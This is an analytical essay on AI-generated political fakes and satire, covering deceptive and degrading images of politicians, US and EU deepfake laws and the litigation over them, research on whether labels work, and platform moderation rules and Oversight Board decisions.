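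The problem is older than image generators. *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* cites a 2016 survey of 55 women parliamentarians from 39 countries, in which 42% said that extremely humiliating or sexually charged images of them had spread on social media. The percentage is only a rough guide, because the sample was small and may not have been typical. At the time, making a convincing fake still took some skill, and there were no apps that let anyone produce a fake nude of a politician.

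## Fakes that are taken for photographs

The consent argument doesn't apply to the envelope picture of Edda Corvin, which shows her fully dressed and taking a bribe that nobody offered her. That picture harms her mainly if people believe it, and it is hard to predict from the picture alone whether they will. Lawmakers who have tried to ban deceptive fakes of politicians have ended up in court against people who make such fakes as jokes.

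### How a joke comes to deceive

A picture *deceives* a viewer if it leads them to believe that it records a real event when that event never happened. Whether it does depends on the image, the viewer and the setting. If a satirical magazine prints the envelope picture under the headline "How the fares were set", few readers will take it for evidence. The same file would do far more damage in a commuters' chat group a week after a bribery rumour. Even there, a passenger who already thinks Corvin is corrupt will probably accept it faster than Corvin's driver, who knows that she was in another city that day.

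A picture meant as a joke can still count as deceptive, because the definition doesn't depend on the maker's intention, though intention does affect how much blame the maker deserves. In December 2025 an X account posted a picture of Donald Trump using a walker, with a caption claiming that it had "leaked" moments after he signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. Lead Stories' *Image Showing President Trump Using Walker Is NOT Real* (2025) suggests that the picture may have been satire, given the timing. Perhaps the maker wanted to show what people can do with a lightly regulated image generator. But the caption was deadpan, and many readers asked the fact-checking site Snopes whether the picture was real.

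Satirists who label their work have only a little more control. In June 2026 an X account posted a picture, labelled as satire, of Brigitte Macron, the French president's wife, pulling away as Trump tried to kiss her at Versailles. Malashenko (2026), in *FAKE Viral Image Of Brigitte Macron Pulling Away From Trump*, found another X user sharing it as real, although the copy still had a visible watermark. In an older case, Full Fact's *Image of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump kissing is AI-generated* traced a supposed photograph of the two rivals to a video montage on the YouTube channel AI Craze. The montage also showed them holding hands on a beach, and few people who watched all of it could have taken it for news, but somebody shared a single frame.

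A photorealistic joke that depends on its caption and setting can start as satire and become a false report the first time someone reposts it without them, even if nobody involved lied.

### The golf-course kiss

On 14 September 2026, two versions of an AI-generated picture of Trump kissing a blonde woman on a golf course appeared online, one clear and one blurry. People who shared them identified the woman as Natalie Harp, his 35-year-old assistant. Rumours of an affair, which Snopes' *Saturday Edition* describes as unproven, probably made the scene easier to believe. *Images of Trump kissing Natalie Harp went viral. They're AI-generated fakes* (Nover and Waldvogel, 2026) reports that the pictures drew millions of views and had no clear origin.

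The clear version was easy to expose. *Desperate Dem Fake AI Hoax of Trump Kissing Young Woman Goes Viral* (Austin, 2026) quotes the Snopes report, which found hands with too many fingers and a watermark from OpenAI's tools. The extra finger is much harder to see in the blurry version, which Austin's article describes as "much more convincing". The article also quotes the user Mr. Reagan, who pointed out that shrinking an AI image makes it very hard to recognise as fake. Mr. Reagan is the online name of Christopher Kohls, whose synthetic parodies led to the best-known American lawsuits over political deepfakes.

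Lowering the quality of a fake can make it more believable, because viewers expect a photograph of a secret kiss to be a poor shot from far away, and blur removes the details that would have given the fake away. A provider that checks its finished images for realism may therefore underestimate how believable they will be. It sees the sharp original, while many of the people the picture deceives will see a copy that somebody has since degraded.

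The White House emailed The Washington Post that "This is clearly a fake photo" and blamed Democrats, but neither the White House nor Austin's headline offers any evidence that Democrats were responsible. Raw Story's *Trump White House scrambles after ‘kissing’ photo with devoted aide goes viral* (2026) dates the response to 16 September, two days after the pictures surfaced. By then other users were already pointing out the sixth finger. Despite these corrections, golf-course pictures of the pair were circulating in late November with a story about an "intimate Thanksgiving getaway". Lead Stories' *AI Watermarks In Pictures Of Trump, Natalie Harp On 'Intimate Thanksgiving Getaway'* (2026) debunked them.

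Some people who tried to check the pictures got the wrong answer. Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, ran them through ZeroGPT, a detector that ranks high in Google searches, and got a rating of "93% real". A second detector gave a similar result. Only a tool that looks for the watermark showed that the pictures came from OpenAI's software, so the watermark helped only people who knew which tool to use. Novak also notes that the woman in the pictures doesn't look much like Harp, so many viewers must have relied on the caption to identify her.

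Harp bears much of the harm. She is a president's aide, and the case for letting citizens humiliate their rulers doesn't obviously extend to an aide whom strangers accuse of sleeping with one. The laws on sexual deepfakes wouldn't help her, because they don't count a kiss between clothed people as intimate.

### Laws against deceptive political fakes

In July 2024 Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". He put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk reposted the video without that label, and it gained more than 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal. In September he signed two laws, AB 2655 and AB 2839, which he said were meant to keep AI from being used to "undermine the public's trust through disinformation" (The Washington Times, 2025), and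 Kohls sued within minutes.

The two California laws, an earlier one in Minnesota and the EU's AI Act treat satire differently:

| Law | Who has to comply | When it applies | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Large online platforms, which must remove or label fakes that users report | Removal in the 120 days before an election, labels for longer | Exempt, but the law doesn't define it |
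| California AB 2839 | People who distribute deceptive fakes of candidates or officials with malice | From 120 days before an election to, in some cases, 60 days after it | Lawful with a prescribed disclaimer |
| Minnesota's deepfake law | Anyone who shares a fake without the target's consent to hurt a candidate or influence an election | The 90 days before an election | No separate exception |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | People and organisations that use AI professionally to make deepfakes | Always | A lighter duty to disclose |

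**California.** A federal judge, John Mendez, ruled against both state laws in August 2025. He held that Section 230, which shields websites from liability, overrides AB 2655 because removing and labelling posts are things publishers do. He did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated free speech.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) explains why Judge Mendez struck down AB 2839. He accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited robocalls, purportedly from Joe Biden, that urged New Hampshire voters not to vote. But AB 2839 punished fakes likely to harm a candidate and not flattering ones, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. It also let almost anyone who received a fake sue, whereas only the injured person can sue for defamation. He thought California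 had ignored narrower options, such as banning false statements about when and where to vote, or funding public education about AI.

He also objected that the law was vague. Whether a fake harms a candidate depends on who watches it, since a synthetic video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and alienate everyone else. The state's lawyer would not say whether Kohls's Harris video broke the law. This refusal was damaging because the video had prompted much of the governor's enthusiasm for the law.

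The ruling on labels matters most to satirists. AB 2839 let them publish a deceptive-looking parody if they labeled it as manipulated "for purposes of satire or parody". The required lettering was so large that it would have filled the screen on many videos. Mendez held that this forced satirists to speak in the government's words and "would kill the joke". California suggested dropping the size rule and keeping the notice. He answered that the notice rule on its own would make satirists label their work but would not require the same of people who set out to deceive.

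His point about singling out satire seems right, but the claim that a compulsory label ruins the joke is less convincing as a general rule. Hustler's page about Jerry Falwell and *South Park*'s naked Trump both came with notices, and Kohls had labelled his own video, though their makers chose the wording and placement. Mendez also found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satire for authentic recordings. He concluded from this that the law covered satire and so went too far, but California could use the same finding to argue that satirical intent doesn't stop a realistic fake from misleading voters.

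His preferred remedies have limits too. A defamation suit takes years, and a candidate who is a public figure has to prove actual malice. Fact-checks are quicker, but the state's expert argued that deepfakes spread too fast for a government to counteract. Users corrected the kissing pictures within days, but the pictures came back in November, which gives some support to both sides.

The injunction against AB 2839 protects only Kohls, the satire site The Babylon Bee and the blogger Kelly Chang Rickert, although other satirists could rely on the same reasoning. California appealed in September 2025, and the argument before the appeals court concerns AB 2655. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, lists no decision as of March 2026.

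**Minnesota.** Minnesota's law makes it a crime to share certain fakes. It has survived so far because its challengers have failed on procedure. The statute defines a deep fake as something "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts" real speech or conduct (Colloton, 2026, *Kohls v. Ellison*). Kohls sued there as well, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. The trial court found that only Franson had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue. It refused to suspend the law, and the appeals court agreed in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the main reason was that Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for urgent relief. In March, her lawyers asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

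X Corp., Musk's social media company, has separately challenged Minnesota's deepfake law. Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed its claim that Section 230 overrides the law and left its free speech claim undecided (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). FindLaw explains that X had not shown that the law injured it. X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state's attorney general asked the judge to dismiss that version too, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

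None of these Minnesota rulings decides whether a state may punish deceptive satire. The definition gives satirists some protection, because a reasonable person wouldn't believe a plainly labelled parody, but it protects them less once the label is gone. Someone who reposts the video without its label could face prosecution if they meant to hurt a candidate, and the original maker would have to argue that a court should judge the video as first published.

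**European Union.** Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires professional users of AI who produce a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, they still have to disclose it, but only in a way that doesn't spoil enjoyment of the work. A line in the credits might be enough for a satirical television programme.

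This addresses Mendez's complaint about notices that fill the screen, but not his objection to compelled speech, which has much less force in European law. The word "evidently" is also a problem for deadpan satirists. The lighter duty fits the *South Park* clip very well, because the lifelike Trump appeared in an obviously satirical show. But the post with the walker picture imitated a news leak, so it was not evidently satirical, and its maker would have to make the ordinary disclosure, which would give the joke away. Like the Act's other duties on users, Article 50(4) hardly applies to an amateur who posts from home for fun.

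### Whether labels work

All this argument about labels assumes that they change what people believe. The experiments suggest that they do, to a limited extent.

The political communication researchers Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick came closest to testing what happens when a satirical fake is shown without its explanation. In 2020 they reported an experiment in which 2,005 people in the UK watched versions of a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Trump. Some saw the full video, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is doing the voice. Others saw only a clip from before the reveal. About one viewer in six believed that Obama had really said it. Cutting the reveal made no clear difference to that share, but it raised the share who were unsure from a little over a quarter to more than a third. Viewers who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. The loss of context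 may therefore do most of its damage by making people more doubtful in general, which harms honest reporters as well as Obama.

Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented 5,750 Americans with invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren. More than two-fifths believed the deepfake videos, but about as many believed the same scandals when presented as text or audio. If that result holds generally, a law aimed only at synthetic media leaves out other lies that are just as effective. Lucas later gave expert evidence for the challengers to California's law.

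Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested several labels on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments, published in 2025, with 7,579 Americans in total. Every label reduced belief in the claim that went with the image. Labels that only identified the image as AI-generated made little difference to whether people said they would share the post or otherwise engage with it. That is understandable, since people share pictures because they find them funny or dislike the target, and neither reason depends on the picture being real. A labelled picture may therefore keep spreading until somebody crops the label off.

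A label may not fully protect the target's reputation. In three experiments published in 2026, with roughly 670 participants in total, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky had people watch a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some received a warning that the video was fake, but many of them still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. The participants did not know the person, so the effect may be weaker for a well-known politician, about whom voters already have opinions, than for a village councillor.

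None of these studies compares a satirical still picture of a politician with and without its caption, which is what the lawmakers and Mendez were arguing about. The findings support using labels as an easy, partial remedy for false belief. They don't support assuming that a label makes a damaging fake harmless, and they give little reason to think that bigger letters would.

### "Just a meme"

Politicians publish deceptive fakes as well as complain about them. In January 2026 the White House posted an image of civil rights attorney Nekima Levy Armstrong, altered to show her in tears after her arrest. Homeland security secretary Kristi Noem had earlier posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, notes that the administration had shared plenty of cartoonlike AI pictures before, but this one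 was realistic. The White House responded to criticism by saying the memes would continue.

A *meme* here is a picture or joke that people copy and adapt online. Calling an image a meme implies that nobody was supposed to believe it. The publishers have a serious case. Political audiences know that official accounts now joke, insult and exaggerate, and followers don't expect a factual record. The alteration invented Armstrong's reaction, but her arrest was real. And if every altered image needed a formal notice, officials would lose a form of ridicule that their opponents use against them every day.

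Critics can answer that the setting makes the deception worse. People expect a government to publish authentic photographs of an arrest it carried out, and nothing in this picture indicated that it was not authentic. Once a government mixes invented photographs with real ones, citizens also have reason to doubt the real ones. The picture is also weak as satire. It has a target, but no visible exaggeration and no clear criticism of anything Armstrong had done. It shows a critic of the government breaking down, which she hadn't done, and she held no power for the joke to mock.

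One way to test the defence is to ask whether the post would still work if every viewer knew at once that the picture was fake. Cartoonish videos that mock an opponent without deceiving anyone pass easily, whatever else is wrong with them. The crying picture seems to fail, because a composed woman with tears added is a strange thing to laugh at. The result is less clear for a picture that Trump's Truth Social account posted on 6 September 2026. It showed the actor Robert De Niro, a fierce critic of Trump, in a "Trump Is My President" T-shirt, with the caption "Even this jerk is beginning to get it!" Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Image Of Robert De Niro With 'Trump Is My President' Shirt*, reports that the picture carried the watermark of OpenAI's tools. Supporters who knew De Niro's views could enjoy it as an absurd joke. But the caption presents the picture as evidence that he had begun to change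 his mind, and whoever posted it may have been fooled as well.

Democrats have done similar things. Newsom's press office shared a doctored image of Trump with a puffy face and added no caption, according to Snopes' *Saturday Edition*. Other users shared it and speculated that the president was seriously ill. The office made no explicit claim, so it could say that it was only mocking his looks. But it gave no context, even though Newsom had signed a law that would have required some satirists to print a disclaimer in very large letters.

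Attack advertisements in the 2026 midterm campaign raised the same problem. In October 2025 the Republican committee for Senate elections released one in which a synthetic Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, cheerfully repeats "every day gets better for us" about a government shutdown. Schumer had said those words to a news outlet, but no footage of him saying them existed. The advertisement carried a small AI label. A month later the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Georgia, showed a synthetic version of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff saying he had only seen a farm on Instagram, a remark Ossoff had never made.

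The committee could defend the Schumer advertisement as a dramatisation, much as a newspaper might illustrate a real quotation. Critics would reply that the grin and tone are invented and account for much of its persuasive effect. The committee can't use the same defence for the Ossoff advertisement, because the words are invented too. Its best defence there is that the line about Instagram is so absurd that viewers will recognise a caricature of an out-of-touch senator. People who know Ossoff well may recognise it, but a voter who has barely heard of him and sees ten seconds of the clip on a phone has much less reason to suspect a joke.

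## Humiliation, harassment and the rules of online platforms

The picture of Edda Corvin licking a rail executive's shoes contains no nudity, and it deceives nobody if it is visibly a drawing. People who object to it must therefore object to the humiliation itself or to how someone uses the picture. *Harassment* is unwanted conduct aimed at a particular person, usually repeated, such as sending that picture to Corvin's daughter forty times in a night. *Group-based contempt* treats a person as inferior because of race, sex, religion, disability or another trait they share with a group. A degrading picture can involve both or neither.

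### Four videos from 2025 and 2026

On 24 February 2025, screens inside the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) played an AI-generated video of Donald Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet, captioned "Long Live the Real King". Musk was then leading the administration's drive to cut staff and spending. Axios' *Fake video of Trump kissing Musk's feet appears at HUD building* (2025) reports that a return-to-office order took effect that day, and that Musk had just told federal employees to list their week's work or be considered to have resigned. The joke was that Musk was the one giving orders. The caption was probably also a response to a mock magazine cover the White House had posted earlier that month, which showed a crowned Trump with the headline "Long Live The King".

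Lead Stories' *HUD Headquarters TV Monitors DID Show Trump Licking Elon Musk's Feet* (2025) confirmed that the video played at the US housing department's headquarters but couldn't trace who made it. The video, which shows Musk with two left feet, had already circulated on social media. The Independent's *Hacker who beamed AI images of Trump kissing Elon Musk’s feet* relays a report that an unnamed high-ranking union official had put it on the screens. HUD told reporters that someone had been "escorted off the property", according to Mediaite's *Feds Identify Hacker Behind Disturbing Trump-Musk Foot-Kissing AI Video*. The department's spokesperson called the stunt a waste of taxpayers' money, while Democrats on a House committee posted "Not all heroes wear capes". One employee told NBC Los Angeles that staff saw it as a sign of resistance.

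**The sombrero video.** On 29 September 2025, hours after meeting Democratic leaders about a looming government shutdown, Trump posted a doctored clip of two of them, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer. Jeffries, who leads the Democrats in the House of Representatives, wears a sombrero and a handlebar moustache while mariachi music plays, and a fake Schumer says "Nobody likes Democrats". According to *The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025), the clip illustrated a false Republican claim that Democrats were closing the government to get free healthcare for illegal immigrants. None of the reports on the clip names its maker.

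Jeffries, who is Black, called the video "racist and fake" and told Trump to "say it to my face", according to TheWrap's *Hakeem Jeffries Slams Trump’s ‘Racist and Fake’ AI Clip*. Trump responded by posting footage of Jeffries complaining in a television interview, again with a moustache and sombrero added. The White House played that second clip on large screens in its press briefing room, according to Nation. Vice President JD Vance laughed off the criticism and told reporters that Trump was poking fun at "the absurdities of the Democrats' positions" (Good Morning America (2025)). Straight Arrow News' *Trump posts AI video falsely showing Schumer, Jeffries denigrating Democrats* reports that the video had 23 million views and that a Republican senator found it hilarious.

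On 18 October 2025, about 7 million people joined "No Kings" protests against Trump. That evening he posted a video in which he wears a crown, flies a fighter jet marked "King Trump" and drops what looks like excrement on the crowds. Washington Examiner's *Trump posts AI video of himself showering protesters with brown liquid* identifies one of the people hit as Harry Sisson, a 23-year-old liberal influencer. The watermark credits the X account @XERIAS_X, according to Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet* (2025). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, defended the post, saying Trump was "using satire to make a point". When the singer Kenny Loggins objected to the video's use of his song "Danger Zone", the White House replied "I FEEL THE NEED FOR SPEED" (Fortune's *White House responds to Kenny Loggins’ demand it stop using ‘Danger Zone’* (2025)).

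Late on 5 February 2026, Trump's account posted a 62-second video, nearly all of it about supposed tampering with voting machines in 2020. For about two seconds near the end, it shows the smiling faces of Barack and Michelle Obama on the bodies of apes. Lead Stories' *Donald Trump DID Post A Video Including A Clip Portraying The Obamas* (2026) confirmed the post and traced the clip to a longer video from @XERIAS_X, the account credited on the jet video.

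Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said the post came from a meme showing Trump as king of the jungle and Democrats as characters from *The Lion King*, and told reporters to stop the "fake outrage". Barrow and Boak (2026) point out in *Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after bipartisan backlash* that the film contains no great apes. Tim Scott, the only Black Republican senator, called the post "the most racist thing I've seen out of this White House". It was deleted by about noon the next day, and the White House blamed a staffer. A source close to Trump told NOTUS that Trump hadn't watched the video beforehand. Trump refused to apologise, saying "I didn't make a mistake", according to Michigan Public's *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas* (2026).

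### Mocking what someone did and what someone is

One way to separate mockery of conduct from group-based contempt is to ask what viewers have to believe to get the joke. For the feet video, they have to believe that Trump defers to Musk, a belief that may be unfair to him but is about how he governs.

The clip shows the Obamas as apes, which doesn't refer to anything they did. It makes sense only to someone who knows the old claim, used by defenders of slavery, that Black people are closer to animals. Ape comparisons have no such history against white people, so showing the Obamas this way is worse than the taunt of showing Joe Biden as a primate eating a banana, as the longer video did. The clip's best defence is that the longer video turned white politicians into animals too, but Trump's post left out all the other animals, so his audience saw only the two Black targets.

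The sombrero video is harder to judge, because Vance could point to a policy that it mocked. But the fake Schumer voice makes the accusation about healthcare for illegal immigrants outright, so the criticism doesn't depend on the hat and the music. They add a joke that works only if viewers accept Mexican dress as shorthand for illegal immigrants. Jeffries isn't Mexican, so much of the contempt falls on people who had no part in the budget dispute. A picture can therefore criticise a policy and express contempt for a group at the same time, and finding a political point in it doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

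The same question applies to disability and religion. Suppose that Corvin uses a wheelchair. A cartoon that shows her in it is a likeness, and one in which she rolls over passengers' toes while collecting fares is a comment on fares. If the joke is that a woman in a wheelchair can't run a railway, the target is disabled people. Similarly, a cartoon about her church's investments in a rail company is about an institution, but the target is people of her faith if the cartoon suggests that they are dirty.

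The jet video expresses contempt for the protesters, but the contempt is not group-based, since they have only an opinion in common. Its main message is that the president despises them, and it gives no reason to think they are wrong. It does refer to their slogan, and a defender could say that it mocks the idea of Trump as a king by exaggerating it.

### When a series of pictures becomes harassment

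Tuquero counted 36 posts with AI imagery on Trump's Truth Social account between his inauguration in January 2025 and late October. Twelve degraded opponents, including Schumer, Jeffries, Obama and, several times, Nancy Pelosi. Trump clearly makes a habit of this, but it's less clear that it is harassment, because the posts were spread over many targets, nearly all of them experienced politicians, and went to his followers rather than directly to the targets.

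Jeffries has the best claim to have been harassed, because Trump repeated the joke after Jeffries objected and the White House then played it to reporters. But Jeffries leads a party in Congress and could answer on national television the next morning, so the exchange of insults looks more like ordinary political conflict than harassment.

The number of pictures alone is a poor measure of harassment. A cartoonist who draws Corvin every day isn't harassing her, but someone who sends her three pictures after she has asked him to stop may well be. It matters more whether the sender aims the pictures at her personally, whether he continues after she objects, and how many others join in. A single post from a large account can start a campaign. The president posted one video showing Sisson, and his followers could easily have sent Sisson thousands of messages without anyone organising them.

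### Mocking the powerful and the weak

Many people hold that satire should "punch up" at the powerful, not "down" at the weak. The powerful can answer back, their decisions affect everyone else, and the people under them may have few other ways to object. The feet video fits this principle well. HUD employees, whose managers expected to lose as much as half their staff, were laughing at the president and the world's richest man. The jet video does the opposite, since a president uses it to humiliate citizens for protesting against him.

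The ape clip is a problem for the principle. Barack Obama held the most powerful office in the world and remains influential, so a rule based only on power would allow it. A supporter could count him as weak because he belongs to a group that has long been degraded, but that would also rule out mocking his record, which would be an odd privilege for a former president and rather condescending to Black politicians. A better rule is that holding office exposes a person's conduct to ridicule, but not their ancestry. Under that rule, Tim Scott could consistently laugh at a cartoon of Obama's foreign policy and still find the ape clip vile.

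Weak people can also deserve mockery. If a protester throws a bottle at a bus driver, a cartoon mocking the protester is fair comment even though he has almost no power. Power is also relative. Sisson has much less than a president but much more than an ordinary user. Political opponents seldom agree about who is oppressing whom, so each side can usually describe its own jokes as punching up.

Power still affects how much ridicule of their conduct people should have to tolerate. A president should have to put up with being shown kissing feet, but ten million people shouldn't see the same picture of a bus driver who gave the wrong change, even though it would mock something he did. The target's power doesn't excuse contempt for a group he belongs to, because its other members see the picture too. Many opponents of *The Spear*, the painting of Jacob Zuma, made this argument.

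### Meta's rules for public figures

Trump posted three of the four videos on his own platform, so other companies' rules affected only the copies. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has the most detailed published rules on this kind of material. Meta's *Bullying and harassment* counts as public figures national and state-level officials, candidates for those offices, people with more than a million followers, and people who receive substantial news coverage. It also has a category of "limited scope" public figures, such as people known mainly for activism or journalism. The protections increase as fame decreases:

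| What a post does | National politician | Limited-scope public figure | Private adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the person's head on a nude body | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Degrades the person while showing them vomiting or defecating | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Compares the person to an animal seen as inferior | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Manipulates the person's image in some other unwanted way | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if the person reports it |

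Some attacks on adult public figures, such as mocking a politician's death or calling their looks inferior, break the rules only if the user purposefully exposes the target to them, for example by tagging the politician in the post. The distinction makes sense because tagging Corvin turns a post about her into one addressed to her.

Meta also removes some *directed mass harassment*, in which many people target someone. For listed people at risk of offline harm, such as election officials and human rights defenders, it removes the attacks wherever they appear. For anyone else, it mainly removes attacks that reach their inbox or profile. The rule does not appear to cover a run of mocking posts about an American party leader.

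Meta's ban on "derogatory sexualised photoshop or drawings" protects everyone. Meta has told the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, that the phrase means images manipulated to sexualise someone in ways they probably wouldn't want. An example is a real person's head on a nude or nearly nude body. Because the ban includes drawings, it covers more than the laws on sexual deepfakes, most of which apply only to realistic images. A felt-tip sketch of Corvin with bare breasts could break Meta's rule even though it would be lawful nearly everywhere.

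The rule on bodily functions would restrict cartoons in the tradition of Gillray and Daumier, who both drew living kings on the toilet. Meta exempts people who died before 1900, so users can post the originals, but a similar cartoon of a serving president would risk removal. The jet video seems to fall outside the rule's wording, which protects people shown defecating but not people shown having excrement dropped on them.

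Meta's separate *Hateful Conduct* policy bans attacks on people because of protected characteristics such as race, sex, religion or disability, but allows attacks on concepts and institutions. Its examples of banned content include comparing Black people to apes, so the ape clip would break the rules even though the bullying policy lets users compare national politicians to animals. A donkey with Jeffries's face would probably be allowed. The argument about the Obamas supports this distinction between a politician's conduct and ancestry.

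Meta's policy on stereotypes probably would not cover the sombrero video. Mexican dress isn't among the stereotypes it lists, and Meta relaxed the policy in January 2025. Citing internal guidance, The Intercept (2025) reported that sweeping claims linking immigrants to crime had become acceptable, while general comparisons to animals were still banned.

Meta allows otherwise hateful content as satire only if the post mocks the hateful elements themselves or attributes them to someone else in order to criticise them, so calling a post satire isn't enough to exempt it from the policy. A cartoon of White House staff giggling as they paste the Obamas' faces onto apes might pass, because it would ridicule the racism. The original clip wouldn't pass, even if its maker meant it as a joke.

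### X, YouTube and TikTok

The other large platforms have similar rules but emphasise different things. X's rule on manipulated media, introduced in 2020 when the site was still Twitter, targets material likely to deceive people and cause harm. It generally allows memes and satire that don't confuse anyone. X also bans dehumanising people because of race or religion, and nude images that use someone's face without consent, although it has formally allowed consensual adult content since 2024. The feet video should therefore be allowed on X, but the ape clip seems to break the rule on dehumanisation.

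**YouTube** changed its harassment policy in December 2019 to ban malicious insults based on traits such as race or sexual orientation, including insults aimed at public officials as well as private people. It also began to act against creators who repeatedly target someone, even if no single video breaks a rule. Since 2024, people have been able to ask YouTube to remove realistic AI versions of themselves. The company considers whether the video is parody and whether the person is a public figure before deciding.

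**TikTok** has been stricter about AI. Its 2023 rules gave users more latitude with public figures than with private people but barred synthetic versions of public figures in endorsements. Its 2024 rules also prohibited misleading AI content that shows a public figure being degraded or harassed. If moderators apply the word "misleading" carefully, the feet video can stay, because nobody thinks Trump really did that. If they treat any realistic AI video as misleading, the rule bans much of the satire that generators make possible.

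### How the Oversight Board has applied Meta's rules

The Oversight Board can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts. Its policy recommendations aren't binding, but Meta has to respond to them within 60 days.

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) dealt with two nude AI images, one of an unnamed Indian woman and one of an unnamed American woman. An Instagram account that posted only AI-made or manipulated images of Indian women shared the first. A user reported it, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically and later closed the appeal the same way. The image of the American woman, which showed someone groping her, appeared in a Facebook group for AI creations. Meta's software removed it because the company had already stored a digital fingerprint of an identical image.

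The Board found that both pictures broke the ban on sexualised photoshop. It rejected labels as a remedy, reasoning that the harm comes from people sharing and viewing the image, not only from being deceived by it. It also asked Meta to replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and "photoshop" with a broader term. The user who posted the American image had said they meant to entertain people, not to degrade anyone. This illustrates why "derogatory" is a poor word for the rule, since the poster's motive has no bearing on whether the woman agreed. Meta's published rule still uses the old wording, and the Board repeated its request in 2026.

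In August 2024 a Facebook user posted an altered poster for the comedy *Dumb and Dumber*, with the faces of Kamala Harris and her running mate Tim Walz on the two leads. As in the original, the pair pinch each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the image as sexualised photoshop, then restored it when the Oversight Board raised the case. In *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections*, the Board called the picture "a commonplace satirical image" and warned that wrongly removing such images could stifle criticism of candidates during an election.

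Meta and the Board reached the same result for different reasons. The Board stressed that the post was obviously political satire, whereas Meta explained only that pinching someone's nipple through clothing doesn't count as sexual activity. By Meta's reasoning, the ban might have applied to an equally obvious joke if the two had been drawn shirtless, since the bullying policy, unlike the hateful conduct policy, has no general exception for satire. The Board asked Meta to publish examples of permitted and prohibited posts under the bullying policy, but Meta declined.

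In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic AI video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appears to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women". The same album included a real photograph of her at a protest against the far right, and the caption made an unsupported accusation of tax evasion. She and another user reported the video, but no human at Meta reviewed it. When the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta decided that the post broke no rules. According to the Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), Meta considered the post satirical and thought too few people had seen it for it to need an AI label.

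The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) overturned that decision on 17 September. A majority found that the video broke the hateful conduct policy by accusing refugees, as a group, of serious sexual crime. A minority thought it was aimed at the councillor's supposed views and that political speech deserved more protection. Most members also thought that, without the hateful content, the video should have been prominently labelled rather than removed. A separate minority would have removed it as misinformation because of the harm and because Meta rarely applies such labels.

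The minority's reading of the video seems closer to how viewers would take it, because the video attributed those words to the councillor to make people hate *her*. Yet the rules gave her little protection, and the Board agreed that the bullying policy didn't require removal because she was a public figure. Treating a local councillor as a public figure is questionable, since Meta's definition covers national and state-level officials and she would presumably qualify only through news coverage. If the fake had shown her mocking pensioners' bus passes, it might have damaged her just as much and stayed online with a label.

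On the same day, the Board overturned another Meta decision about a woman with even less power. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes an altered news interview with a young volunteer for a group that promotes health education among women and girls from ethnic minorities. The video presents her as a newly appointed health official who gives advice on diet and exercise while eating junk food. Meta had left the video up because it made no explicit statement about her looks and the rule on manipulated images doesn't cover invented conduct. This is close to what people mean by punching down. The volunteer hadn't claimed the office, so the video mocked her for conduct its maker had invented.

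### What a host can see and a generator can't

In most of these cases, the decisive evidence came from outside the picture. Meta used the hashtags, the account's name and the group in which the image appeared to conclude that the explicit pictures were AI-made and that their purpose was "sexual rather than artistic". None of this evidence is available when someone asks a generator for a picture, because the caption and the audience don't exist yet.

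Bluesky's handling of the feet video shows how much context can matter. Its moderators deleted journalist Marisa Kabas's footage of the HUD screens as "non-consensual explicit material". 404 Media's *Bluesky Deletes AI Protest Video of Trump Sucking Musk's Toes* concedes that neither Trump nor Musk had consented. But the footage documented a protest inside a government building, and Bluesky restored it after re-evaluating what it called the "newsworthy context". When the video was generated, the AI provider would have had only a request to show one man kissing another's feet, and couldn't have known that the result would become news.

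Hosts can also find out whether the person depicted objects. Meta removes some content only after the person in it reports it, so a politician who likes a rude picture of himself can let it stay up. But this can leave people unprotected if they don't know that a picture exists. In the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), a friend reported a sexualised AI video of a private woman who had closed her account. Meta told the Board that it had no indication she was a real person, because she hadn't reported the video herself. The Board said that AI-generated sexual impersonation should count as non-consensual by default, and that users should be able to name friends who can report on their behalf.

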